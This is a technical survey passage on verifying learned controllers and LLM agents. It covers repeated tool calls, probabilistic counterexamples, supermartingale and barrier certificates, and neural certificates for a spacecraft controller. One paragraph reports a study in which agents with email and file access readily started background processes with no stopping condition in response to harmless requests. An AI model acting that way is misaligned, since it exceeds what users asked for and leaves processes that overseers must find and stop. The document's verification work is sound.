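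Looping runs failed more often than the others, but many succeeded. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. The larger model Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. A repeated call is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the agent is stuck.

In another experiment, the researchers took 300 histories and made two versions of each, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. The record, which distinguishes the state at a second attempt from the state at the first, therefore strongly affects what the agent does next. Summaries may also make true recurrence possible, since an agent that keeps shortening its history could arrive at the same text twice.

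Other studies found agents that eventually stop repeating themselves. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) examined web agents that had repeated the same invalid action three times. Some then tried something else, and not all of those mentioned the repetition in their reasoning. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a mechanical puzzle and often repeated whole sequences of actions. It eventually stopped repeating them, but frequently ran out of permitted actions before solving the puzzle. The runs that ended this way show only that the model missed a deadline. Repetition may become rarer as models improve, since *TIDE* (2026) found that larger models loop less than smaller ones from the same family.

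The program around the model can also be at fault. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles of model calls or tool calls without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one project, the program calls the model again as long as the model requests another web search, and adds each request and result to the history.

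This evidence does not establish a closed recurrent set. The program in that example stops as soon as the model stops requesting searches, so the code alone proves only that nothing forces it to stop. Proving that it runs forever would require showing that the model requests another search after every possible longer history, which is far beyond what current network verifiers can do.

Some processes that agents leave running are easier to check than the agents themselves. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email and files readily started background processes with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests. When such a process is ordinary code that contains no model, the methods for programs apply directly. For the agent itself, the practical remedy is a fixed limit on the number of calls, which serves as a deadline. A log can then show whether the agent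 missed it.

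## When the controller or the environment is random

The language-model agents just described usually choose their output partly at random, so the same history can lead to different actions. Many other learned controllers do the same. For example, some reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy that gives each action a probability, and the controller draws an action according to those probabilities. The environment can also be random, as when a robot's wheels slip on some steps and grip on others.

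Requirements for a system with a random controller or environment often allow some risk, as in "hit the wall with probability at most 0.001" or "reach the dock with probability at least 0.95". A single trace can't refute either requirement. A log of a collision shows that collisions are possible, but not that their probability exceeds 0.001.

### Markov chains

A *Markov chain* consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probability of each possible next state. The probability of a finite trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In a Markov decision process, the next state also depends on an action. A frozen policy fixes the action in each state, or the probability of each action, so the closed loop is a Markov chain unless something other than the policy has choices whose probabilities are unknown, such as a person who may or may not open a door. In that case, the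 closed loop remains a decision process.

Lassos lose most of their value as evidence when steps are random, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a robot repeats a loop with probability 0.99 each time, it completes 1,000 rounds with probability about 0.00004 and continues forever with probability 0. A lasso has positive probability only if every step in its loop is certain.

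### A set of bad traces

Suppose a robot drives onto a wet patch with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a safe, dry route. At each step on the patch, it crashes with probability 0.1, stays on the patch with probability 0.5, and gets off safely with probability 0.4. The overall probability of a crash must be at most 0.03.

| Trace | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| start, patch, crash | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
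| start, patch, patch, crash | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.03 |
| start, patch, patch, patch, crash | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.035 |

The three traces together are probable enough to refute the requirement, but no single one is. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines a counterexample as a set of finite traces that each end at their first violation and whose total probability exceeds the permitted risk. No trace in the set is the beginning of another, so the total counts no run twice.

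Han and colleagues find the most probable bad trace by giving each step of probability P the length −log P. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding these lengths, so the most probable bad trace is the shortest path to a violation, which a standard graph search can find. They then add the second-shortest path, the third-shortest and so on until the paths' total probability exceeds the bound, which gives a counterexample with as few traces as possible.

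If a robot's probability of crashing is required to be at most some bound, finitely many traces are enough to show a violation. They may not be enough if the probability must be less than the bound. For example, if the crashing traces have probabilities 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, the robot crashes with probability exactly 0.04. This violates "less than 0.04", but the total probability of any finite set of these traces is below 0.04.

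An auditor can still replay each trace by supplying the random outcomes along with the starting state. The replay confirms that the trace is possible but doesn't check its probability, which comes from the model. If the robot actually stays on the patch with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, and gets off more often, the crash probability is 0.029 and the robot meets the requirement. So the auditor should also ask where the probabilities came from.

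### Critical subsystems

Loops can make the list of traces very long. If each pass through a loop ends in a violation with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to another pass, refuting a bound of 0.5 takes 69 traces that differ only in the number of passes. When Han and colleagues tested their method on a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, some sets grew to millions of traces. They propose merging traces into regular expressions, which can describe any number of passes with one symbol.

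A *critical subsystem*, another compact form of counterexample, is a fragment of the model in which the probability of reaching a bad state already exceeds the bound (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014, *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*). For the robot, the start, the patch and the crash form a critical subsystem. If c is the probability of crashing from the patch, then c = 0.1 + 0.5c, so c = 0.2, and the probability of crashing from the start is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many bad traces. The subsystem also leaves out the dry route, so an engineer can see that the patch is the place to look.

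A subsystem with fewer states is easier to read, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete when the model includes choices as well as probabilities. Ábrahám and colleagues describe optimisation methods that find the smallest subsystem, and faster searches that find a small one but not always the smallest. These methods need a finite model with known probabilities. Applying them to a neural policy would require first dividing its states into cells, which can produce spurious counterexamples.

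### Why "never" is hard to promise

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If each step carries a risk of one in a million, the probability of at least one violation in that hour is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%. After a day it is 58%, and over an unlimited run it is 1. A controller whose risk per step never falls below some fixed positive number therefore can't satisfy "never", or even "never, with probability 0.95".

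Under some common models, no controller can meet a requirement that the cart never hit the wall. Engineers often describe disturbances with a normal distribution, which gives a gust of any size some probability. If such gusts push a parked cart at every step, it eventually hits the wall with probability 1, whatever the policy did before parking. Bounding the gusts or letting the cart lock its wheels in the dock avoids this. Otherwise, the requirement needs to limit the risk over a set time, for example to one in a million per hour. At ten steps a second, that is about 3 in 100 billion per step.

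### Groups of states with no way out

For liveness, the evidence is a group of goal-free states that the system can't leave, along with the probability of entering it. In a finite Markov chain, the relevant groups are *bottom components*, where the system can reach every state from every other but can't get out. With probability 1, a run eventually enters some bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often.

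A run that never reaches the goal therefore ends up, with probability 1, in a bottom component that doesn't contain the goal. The requirement "reach the goal with probability at least p" fails exactly when the probability of entering such components without visiting the goal first exceeds 1 − p. Han and colleagues use this to reduce the liveness question to the one they had already solved, by treating these components as the bad states. They then collect finite traces into these components until the traces' total probability exceeds 1 − p.

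If the model is still a decision process, the counterpart is an *end component*, a group of states where each state has at least one choice that keeps the system inside the group, and where these choices let the system reach every state in the group. Whoever makes the choices can keep the system there forever, so the auditor needs both the group and the choices, as with recurrent sets that aren't closed.

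For real-valued states, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, define an *absorbing set* as one that the system, once inside, stays in with probability 1 at every step. This is a probabilistic version of the closed recurrent set. However, with infinitely many states, a run can miss the goal even if every absorbing set contains the goal. Suppose a robot on an endless road starts one metre from its goal, and each step takes it a metre further away with probability 2/3 and a metre closer with probability 1/3. The robot can reach the goal from anywhere, so every absorbing set contains it, but with probability 1/2 the robot drifts away for ever without reaching the goal.

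### The robot in the corner

Suppose a robot enters a corner with probability 0.1 and then turns left and right forever. Otherwise it reaches its goal. The requirement "reach the goal with probability at least 0.95" fails because the robot misses the goal with probability 0.1, which is more than the permitted 0.05.

If the robot strictly alternates between left and right, this failure is a lasso with probability 0.1. If it flips a coin before each turn, every infinite sequence of turns has probability 0. In both cases the robot enters the same group of states in the corner with the same probability, so the group is better evidence than a single sequence.

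Now suppose the policy occasionally tries a random action, which frees the robot from the corner with probability 0.01 per step, after which it soon reaches the goal. The corner is no longer a closed group, and the robot reaches the goal with probability 1, or *almost surely*. Traces in which it stays in the corner for ever still exist, but together they have probability 0, so we can disregard them, as we could under a fairness assumption.

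Once in the corner, however, the robot has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13, of still being there after 200 steps. Random exploration has restored liveness, but a robot that starts in the corner fails the deadline "reach the goal within 200 steps with probability 0.95". It would need about 300 steps to leave the corner with that probability. In the task as a whole, only a tenth of runs enter the corner, so about 1.3% of all runs are still stuck after 200 steps there. This is acceptable if the requirement allows 5% of runs to be late, but not if it allows only 1%.

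Developers often train a policy with random exploration, then deploy it to always take the most probable action. In this example, that change would bring the trap back. An auditor should check the version that will run, including how it chooses its actions. Leaving exploration on is not always safe, because a random action next to a wall or a person could cause a collision.

### Certificates that fall on average

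A verifier can prove a probabilistic requirement by using a function V that gives every state a number and checking how V changes on average in one step. If V never rises on average, its values along a run form a *supermartingale*. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys three certificates of this kind, all of which use a V that is never negative.

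| Certificate | Further conditions on V | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking supermartingale | Outside the goal, V falls on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step | The system reaches the goal with probability 1 |
| Stochastic barrier function | V is at most 1 at every start and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, and below that level it never rises on average | The system stays safe for ever with probability at least p |
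| Reach-avoid supermartingale | V has the same limits, and falls on average by at least ε per step until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p) | The system reaches the goal, without entering an unsafe state first, with probability at least p |

For the corner with exploration, we can use a ranking supermartingale V that is 100 in the corner, 11 at the start and 0 at the goal. The average next value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 from the corner and 0.1 × 100 = 10 from the start, so V falls by an average of ε = 1 from both. This proves that the robot reaches the goal almost surely. The average number of steps to the goal is at most V/ε, which is 100 from the corner.

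The barrier function V works like a gambler's money. A gambler who has 1 coin and plays only fair or losing games ends up with 25 coins with probability at most 1/25, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. For the wet patch, V can be 1 at the start, 5 on the patch, 25 at the crash and 0 everywhere else. From the start, the average next value is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and from the patch it is 0.1 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. V never rises on average, so the robot crashes with probability at most 1/25, or 0.04.

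A barrier function can also refute a liveness requirement if the goal replaces the unsafe states. For the robot that drifts away along the road, let V be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ at a distance of n metres from the goal. V is 1 at the start and 2 at the goal, and its expected value stays the same at each step, so the probability that the robot never reaches the goal is at least 1/2. An auditor could ask for such a function when there is no closed group to report.

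*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists other certificates for more complicated requirements, including visiting a place infinitely often and satisfying any given formula in linear temporal logic.

### What verifiers have proved about neural controllers

In Chatterjee and colleagues' method, V is a second neural network. A learner trains V and usually adjusts the policy too. A verifier then checks the conditions and returns the states where they fail, and the learner trains on those. Such a state is a counterexample to the proposed certificate, not to the requirement, since the policy may meet the requirement even if V is badly chosen.

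The average value of V at the next state is the hardest part to check, because no general formula gives the average output of a neural network. So the verifier splits the possible disturbances into cells, bounds V on each cell and combines the bounds. It does this at each point on a grid of states, and requires V to fall on average by an extra margin large enough to guarantee a decrease from all nearby states too. A steeper V needs a larger margin and a finer grid.

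The certificate V has to be steep to prove a requirement with high probability. For a probability of 0.999999, it must rise from 1 at the start to a million in unsafe states. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also compute tighter bounds on how steep the networks can be. Their policies have three hidden layers of 128 neurons and must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state.

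| State variables | Highest probability proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (four tasks) | 0.999999 | under 3 minutes on average |
| 3 (triple integrator) | 0.999999 | about 8 minutes |
| 3 (planar robot) | 0.9999 | about 7 minutes |
| 4 (one task) | 0.9999 | within 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

Without the logarithm and the tighter bounds, the same procedure reached at most 0.8 on two of the four smallest tasks and proved nothing on a third task. In these results, the learner could adjust the policy during the proof. An auditor with a frozen policy can run the same procedure and train only V, but can't use a failed proof to improve the policy.

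In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) handle systems that move continuously under random disturbances. They divide the state space into cells and define a training loss that is zero only if the certificate's conditions hold everywhere. They trained neural controllers and certificates together for four systems with two or three state variables and proved a probability of at least 0.95 for each. The most realistic was a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt as it changes from hovering to forward flight. It took 167,411 cells and almost 23 hours. The largest system they certified had five variables and took 32 hours, but it had linear drift and no neural controller.

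These systems are much smaller than the quadrotor with 12 state variables that reachability tools can handle when nothing is random. But a supermartingale certificate covers runs of any length, while the quadrotor proof covers 50 decisions.

Reinforcement learning may already produce part of such a certificate. Many algorithms learn a *value function*, which estimates the future reward from each state. Abate and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that almost surely meets its requirement can be turned into a certificate, provided the average waiting time is bounded. In the corner example, suppose the reward is 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. The value is then 100 at the goal and 49.75 in the corner. Subtracting each value from 100 gives 0 at the goal and 50.25 in the corner, and from the corner the result falls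 by about 0.5 per step on average. The researchers have so far tested this only on a small grid world, where they could compute the values exactly. A neural network's estimate of the value would still need checking at every state.

### What sampling can establish

Sampling runs requires only a simulator. If N independent runs contain no violation, the probability of a violation in a run is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs therefore give a bound of 0.3%. Bounding the risk at one in a million per hour would require about three million simulated hours, or 340 years, without a violation.

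Such a bound depends on how the starting states were chosen. If they were chosen at random, it limits the average risk over all starts, but requirements usually apply to every start. The CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 10⁸ sampled starts would pass almost any test of average risk.

Sampled runs, like any finite log, can't refute a liveness property on their own, but they can when combined with a model. Suppose an auditor has proved from the model that the corner is a closed group, and 100 of 1,000 simulated runs enter it. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true probability of entering it is at least 0.06, which is enough to refute "reach the goal with probability 0.95". This evidence is weaker than a replayable trace because it allows a 5% chance of error, but the auditor can make that chance as small as they like by adding runs.

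Verifiers can also sample states instead of runs. Kong and colleagues check a certificate's conditions at random states and adjust the last layer of its network, which has d adjustable numbers, until the conditions hold at all of them. With confidence 1 − δ, the conditions then fail on at most a fraction ε of the state space, weighted by how the states were drawn, if the number of samples is at least

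2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula. With a million samples, the method handled a system with ten variables in 94 seconds and left at most 0.013% of the state space unchecked, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. But many of the controller's runs might pass through that remainder, so the certificate proves nothing about the probability of success unless its conditions hold there too.

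After deployment, sampling can reveal that a proof no longer applies. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot 10 units from its target. Each step moves the robot 0.01 closer, or 0.01 further away if it slips. In the model it slips with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average and serves as a ranking supermartingale. The real floor has a slope between positions 3 and 7, where the robot slips more often.

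Their monitor bets against the certificate, starting with 1 unit of wealth and placing a stake before each step. With the largest stake, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75. If the robot slips with probability 1/4, the wealth stays the same on average, so by the gambler's argument the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. Six slips in a row from the start are enough to trigger the alarm.

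An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but the robot may still reach its target. If it slips with probability 0.75 at the steepest point, it eventually gets over the slope with probability 1, although this would typically take far longer than the age of the universe. If it always slips there, it never gets past position 5, and the positions from 5 upwards form a closed group that does not contain the goal.

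## Proving that no violation exists

When the searches find nothing, a violation may still exist in runs they did not cover. To rule out every violation, an auditor should ask for a *certificate*, a set or function with conditions that a solver can check one step at a time. If the conditions hold for every possible step, the certificate covers runs of any length, because a run is a sequence of steps. The solver needs only one copy of the policy, even for runs that last thousands of steps.

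| Requirement | Certificate to demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Never do something bad | Inductive invariant or barrier function | No step leaves a set that contains no bad state |
| Eventually reach a goal | Ranking function | Every step outside the goal lowers the function by at least a fixed amount |
| Converge to a point | Lyapunov function | Every step lowers the function by at least a fixed fraction |
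| Reach a goal and avoid bad states on the way | Reach-while-avoid certificate | The function falls until the goal, and bad states have values too high to reach |

### Invariants and barrier functions

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains every permitted starting state and that no step leads out of. If it also contains no bad state, the controller is always safe. For controller C, which moves the cart by −0.3 while x is above 0.5, the positions above 0 form such a set.

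Often the invariant has to be smaller than the set of all safe states. Controller B, which moves by −0.6, is safe if the cart only starts with 1.8 < x ≤ 2. But the positions above 0 are not an invariant for it, because the step from 0.55 leads into the wall. To prove this case by k-induction, the verifier had to assume something about the length of the track. An invariant made of four intervals needs no such assumption:

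(1.8, 2] → (1.2, 1.4] → (0.6, 0.8] → (0, 0.2]

Each step takes the cart from one interval to the next until it reaches the last one, where it stays. None of the intervals contains the position 0.55.

A *barrier function* h describes an invariant with a number. It is at least 0 at every permitted start and negative in every bad state, and no step may take it from one side to the other. (Some papers reverse the signs.) The tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a common stricter condition for systems that move continuously: h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to h itself. It therefore shrinks more and more slowly near the edge and never becomes negative. For a system that moves in steps, the same idea gives

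h(next state) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x), for some a between 0 and 1

Controller A meets this condition with h(x) = x − 1 and a = 1/2, because it halves the cart's distance from 1 at each step. This proves that the cart never touches the wall, and also that it never docks, since the dock is on the same side of 1 as the wall.

### Ranking functions and Lyapunov functions

A *ranking function* V measures the remaining distance to the goal. Every step outside the goal must lower V by at least some fixed ε > 0, and V must have a lower bound. A run can then take at most (starting value − lower bound)/ε steps before it reaches the goal. Without the fixed amount, a function could fall at every step of a run that never reaches the goal, as the position does under controller A.

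Control engineers more often use a *Lyapunov function*, which is 0 at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step. After t steps, the function is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the system gets arbitrarily close to the resting point but may never reach it.

Controller A has a valid Lyapunov function on the positions from 1 to 2, V(x) = x − 1 with κ = 1/2, but it proves that the cart converges to 1, which is the wrong place. An auditor who receives a proof of stability should therefore check that the resting point lies inside the goal, with a margin around it. If it does, the cart enters the goal after finitely many steps.

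Near the resting point, V and its decrease both shrink towards 0, so even a tiny error in the verifier's bounds can hide the decrease. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) therefore leaves out a small region where V is below some level. Li and colleagues state a theorem that justifies this. Suppose V falls fast enough wherever it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and no run can escape through the edge of the region that the verifier checked. Then every run that starts with V at most c₂ eventually enters the region where V is at most c₁. If that region lies inside the goal, this proves that all these runs reach the goal.

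### The learn-and-check loop

A person can guess a certificate for the cart, but rarely for a neural policy. The usual method is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), the same loop of learning and checking used for random systems. A learner proposes a function that fits the examples collected so far, and a checker either proves that the function is a certificate or returns a counterexample for the next round. For both safety and liveness, each counterexample is a single starting state or a single step. It shows that the proposed function is not a certificate, but the controller may still satisfy the property.

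Suppose the learner proposes V(x) = x for the cart, and V must fall by 0.3 at every position from 0.5 to 2. The table includes a fifth hand-made controller, E, which moves the cart by −0.1 while x is above 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in place.

| Controller | Step from 1.2 | Fall in V | Result of the check | What the cart really does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.2 → 0.9 | 0.3 | passes, here and everywhere else | docks within 5 steps |
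| A | 1.2 → 1.1 | 0.1 | fails | never docks |
| E | 1.2 → 1.1 | 0.1 | fails | docks within 15 steps |

The checker can return the same step, from 1.2 to 1.1, for a controller that never docks and for E, which always docks. An auditor who took that step as evidence against a controller would be wrong about E.

Further rounds of the loop distinguish controller E from controller A. If the learner chooses functions of the form V(x) = cx, it must raise c from 1 to 3 to make the step from 1.2 to 1.1 count as a fall of 0.3. For controller E, V(x) = 3x passes everywhere, so the cart docks. For controller A, the checker now returns the step from 1.1 to 1.05, and the learner must raise c to 6. The next counterexample is the step from 1.05 to 1.025, and c has to double again. The loop never ends for A, and no other choice of function would end it, because A never docks and a valid ranking function would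 prove that it does.

Controller B passes the same check as C, because every step it takes from a position above 0.5 lowers V(x) = x by 0.6, yet its step from 0.55 goes into the wall. The argument for arrival assumes that the cart stays among the positions the checker examined until it docks, so a ranking function needs an invariant to go with it.

### One function for reaching and avoiding

For the task of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, Mandal and colleagues use a single function V with two levels, β and a higher one, α:

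- V is at most β at every permitted start.
- Wherever V is at most β outside the goal, the next step lowers V by at least ε.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the system reaches the goal, so it never rises to α, and the system avoids every unsafe state on the way. V also has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever, and the system must reach the goal.

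For the cart, let V equal x at every position x > 0 and equal 3 at the wall, with β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 0.3. Controller C passes. Controller B fails at 0.55, where the next step raises V from 0.55 to 3. If the cart starts only where 1.8 < x ≤ 2, the learner can repair the certificate by also assigning 3 to every position from which B hits the wall. The learner can't do this for the full range of starts, because that range includes some of those positions.

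These conditions apply only until the system reaches the goal, so they don't prove that it stays safe afterwards. In the model where a draught moves the cart by up to 0.05 per step, controller C still lowers V by at least 0.25 per step until the cart docks, so the certificate is valid with ε = 0.25. But the draught can still push the parked cart into the wall. If the cart must never hit the wall, the auditor also needs an invariant that covers the time after docking.

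### Four conditions for any temporal-logic requirement

Robots that must answer requests or visit places repeatedly need a more general certificate. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe and colleagues train one for any formula in linear temporal logic. They run the system together with a Büchi automaton for *violations*. The certificate consists of an invariant, which is a set of pairs of a system state and an automaton state, and a rank for every pair in it. It must meet four conditions:

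1. Every starting pair is in the invariant.
2. No step leads out of the invariant.
3. No step inside the invariant raises the rank.
4. Every step from an accepting state of the automaton lowers the rank.

The first two conditions keep every run inside the invariant, where the other two apply. There, each visit to an accepting state lowers the rank, and the rank never rises. The rank can fall only finitely many times because its possible values, like the whole numbers from 0 up, contain no endless descending sequence. A run can therefore visit accepting states only finitely many times. A violation would have to visit them infinitely often, so none exists.

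The six-bit counter from an earlier section, which satisfies a U b because b holds at 60, shows what the invariant and the rank each do. While the automaton waits for b, it is in an accepting state, so every step must lower the rank. The rank is 61 when the count is 0 and falls by 1 with each step, reaching 1 when b arrives. The automaton then moves to a non-accepting state with rank 0. A second accepting state, which the automaton can never leave, is for traces in which a stops holding before b arrives. No rank could keep falling there, so the invariant has to exclude that state. For a pure safety requirement, the certificate only has to exclude such states.

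Giacobbe and colleagues represent both parts with one small neural network for each state of the automaton. The network's output is the rank, and a pair belongs to the invariant if its rank is at most some threshold. The second condition then follows from the others, because a rank that never increases can't rise above the threshold.

The learner starts with no examples and a linear function. If no function of the current size fits the examples, it tries a larger one, first adding a hidden layer with one neuron and then widening that layer, for up to five attempts. Linear functions alone completed 48% of the tasks, each within nine seconds, and the full procedure completed 87%.

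The 634 tasks came from eleven hardware designs. Each tool had five hours per task, and the table shows how many tasks it completed.

| Kind of requirement | Tasks | Neural certificates | ABC | nuXmv | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Pure liveness | 219 | 192 | 78 | 180 | 110 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 96 | 154 | 129 |

The neural method was faster than the best other tool on 66% of the pure liveness tasks and 61% of the combined ones. On 18% of the combined tasks, every other tool ran out of time. The neural method had no advantage on pure safety tasks, most of which the established tools already finish within a second.

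These results provide little evidence about learned policies, because the neural network in this study is the proof and the system under test is an ordinary digital circuit with finitely many states. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the designs as textbook-level and note that other workloads may behave differently. A neural policy adds real-valued states and a second network that runs at every step.

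### Certificates for a learned spacecraft controller

Mandal and colleagues produced certificates for a controller trained with reinforcement learning. The controller steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another in two dimensions, so the state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target and obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer.

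In simulation, docking was easier than staying safe. A policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 runs but stayed safe in only 5% of them. Most of the tested networks needed at least 50 steps on average to dock, which is too many for a query that contains one copy of the network per step.

The proof uses a policy with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. Each round trains both networks together, and then the solver Marabou looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the next round adds points near it to the training data. Each task had five attempts, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt.

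The plain method failed in all but one attempt across five tasks, which allowed starting positions up to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres from the target along each axis. The one success was on the smallest region. The researchers then fixed the certificate's value in advance at the goal and in the unsafe states, as we did for the cart's wall, so that the network had to learn only the rest. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for 2 metres, after about two hours on average. Two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none succeeded for 4 or 5.

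To cover larger regions, they chained certificates. The first controller takes the spacecraft from nearby positions to the target. The second starts further out and only has to reach the region that the first certificate covers, and so on. Building a chain of five controllers that covered starting positions up to 11 metres away took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage and leaving out the three failed attempts at the first stage.

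The chain is strong evidence that certificates can work for learned controllers, but under conditions that an auditor rarely has. The loop changed the policies until they passed, and the final system switches between five of them. With a frozen policy, the loop could adjust only the certificate. The task is also simplified. According to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), the full motion of a docking spacecraft, including its rotation, has 13 state variables.

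### Faster checks

Much of the recent progress comes from bound propagation, the technique behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. It handles boxes of states, but a certificate's conditions usually apply only where V is below some level ρ, a region with a curved edge. Li and colleagues rewrite the condition to require that, at every state in the box, either V is at least ρ or the next step lowers V enough and stays in the box.

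The learn-and-check loop can produce certificates that are correct but slow to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, 2024) explain that the loop trains on individual counterexamples, while the verifier has to bound the function over whole boxes. A function can meet its conditions at every point and still have loose bounds. They train on the bounds instead, splitting the boxes that fail, and pass the final boxes to the verifier.

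Their largest test was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

| What the controller receives | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, training on bounds | Growth of the certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor readings only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup, a factor of 5, for a quadrotor controller trained this way. The size of the certified region may matter more than the speed. Shi and colleagues point out that a learner can satisfy the conditions trivially by making V large almost everywhere, so that the conditions apply to almost no state. An auditor should therefore check that the certified region contains every permitted starting state.

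*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) also compares its method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. On two benchmarks with two layers of 64 neurons, the paper's method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes. On two others, including one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the new method took at most 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The new method's hardest case took 36 minutes and required over three million regions.

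A *control barrier function* requires only that every state in the set has *some* action that keeps the system safe. Finding one proves that a safe controller exists, but the frozen policy may choose a different action. To certify the policy, the verifier has to check this condition for the action the policy actually chooses. Otherwise the machine needs a safety filter that overrides the policy when necessary.

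*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the competition, which α,β-CROWN won and which had two sets of problems of this kind. One set is about safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The other is about the stability of a planar quadrotor, but replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof about that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

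Proof may not be feasible for larger systems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* describes formal verification as the strongest of its methods for checking a controller, but says that verification "can be hard to scale up". The paper's weaker alternative, sampling trajectories, works in any number of dimensions.

### Margins and rounding

A certificate with a very small ε is a weak proof in practice. The spacecraft certificates require V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. V is at most 1 at the start and −10 at the goal, so a descent from 1 at that rate would take 110 million steps. The proof of arrival is correct, but anyone who needs a useful deadline has to prove one separately.

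A rounding error in the policy's action could also cancel such a small fall, since neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Verifiers mostly model the policy with exact numbers, so their proofs may not cover the rounding that happens in deployment.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of a similar problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a condition only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be right under the rules. A counterexample that depends on a tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴ in the network's output no longer overturns another tool's proof. An auditor can avoid most of this trouble by asking for an ε well above the rounding error.

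### When no certificate turns up

If the loop ends without a certificate, the controller may violate its requirement. But the network may also be too small to represent a valid certificate, the learner may have missed one that exists, or the verifier may have run out of time. Giacobbe and colleagues' results show that a failure can be weak evidence of a violation. Their method completed only 4 of the 20 pure safety tasks for one design, while each of the three established tools completed all 20. Only two of the method's failures across the whole study were time-outs. The rest had causes such as crashes of the optimisation software, numerical errors and settings under which no solution existed.

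For a deterministic system with finitely many states, a certificate exists if the controller meets its requirement. The set of reachable states is an invariant, and the number of steps left until the goal is a ranking function. But that function may be as complicated as the system, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

With real-valued states, a particular kind of certificate may not exist at all. Controller D, which doubles the cart's distance from 1 until it can dock, has no common deadline. A reach-while-avoid certificate implies such a deadline, because V starts at or below β and loses at least ε per step, so D can't have one. It does have a ranking function, which is 0 in the dock and

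V(x) = 1 − log₂(x − 1)

for positions above 1. Each step lowers V by at least 1, but V grows without limit as the start approaches 1. An ordinary neural network can't represent such a function, because its output is bounded on a bounded range of inputs. Abate describes the question of when a certificate must exist as newer and less explored than the search for conditions that are sufficient.

An auditor can still learn something from a failed attempt. A certificate for a smaller set of starts is a proof for those starts, and further searches should concentrate on the rest of the range. The failing steps can also point to a violation. For controller A, they get closer and closer to 1 whatever function the learner tries, which suggests that the cart gets stuck there. The closed recurrent set 1 < x ≤ 2 then proves the violation. If neither a certificate nor a violation is found, the report on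 the controller should give the result as "unknown".

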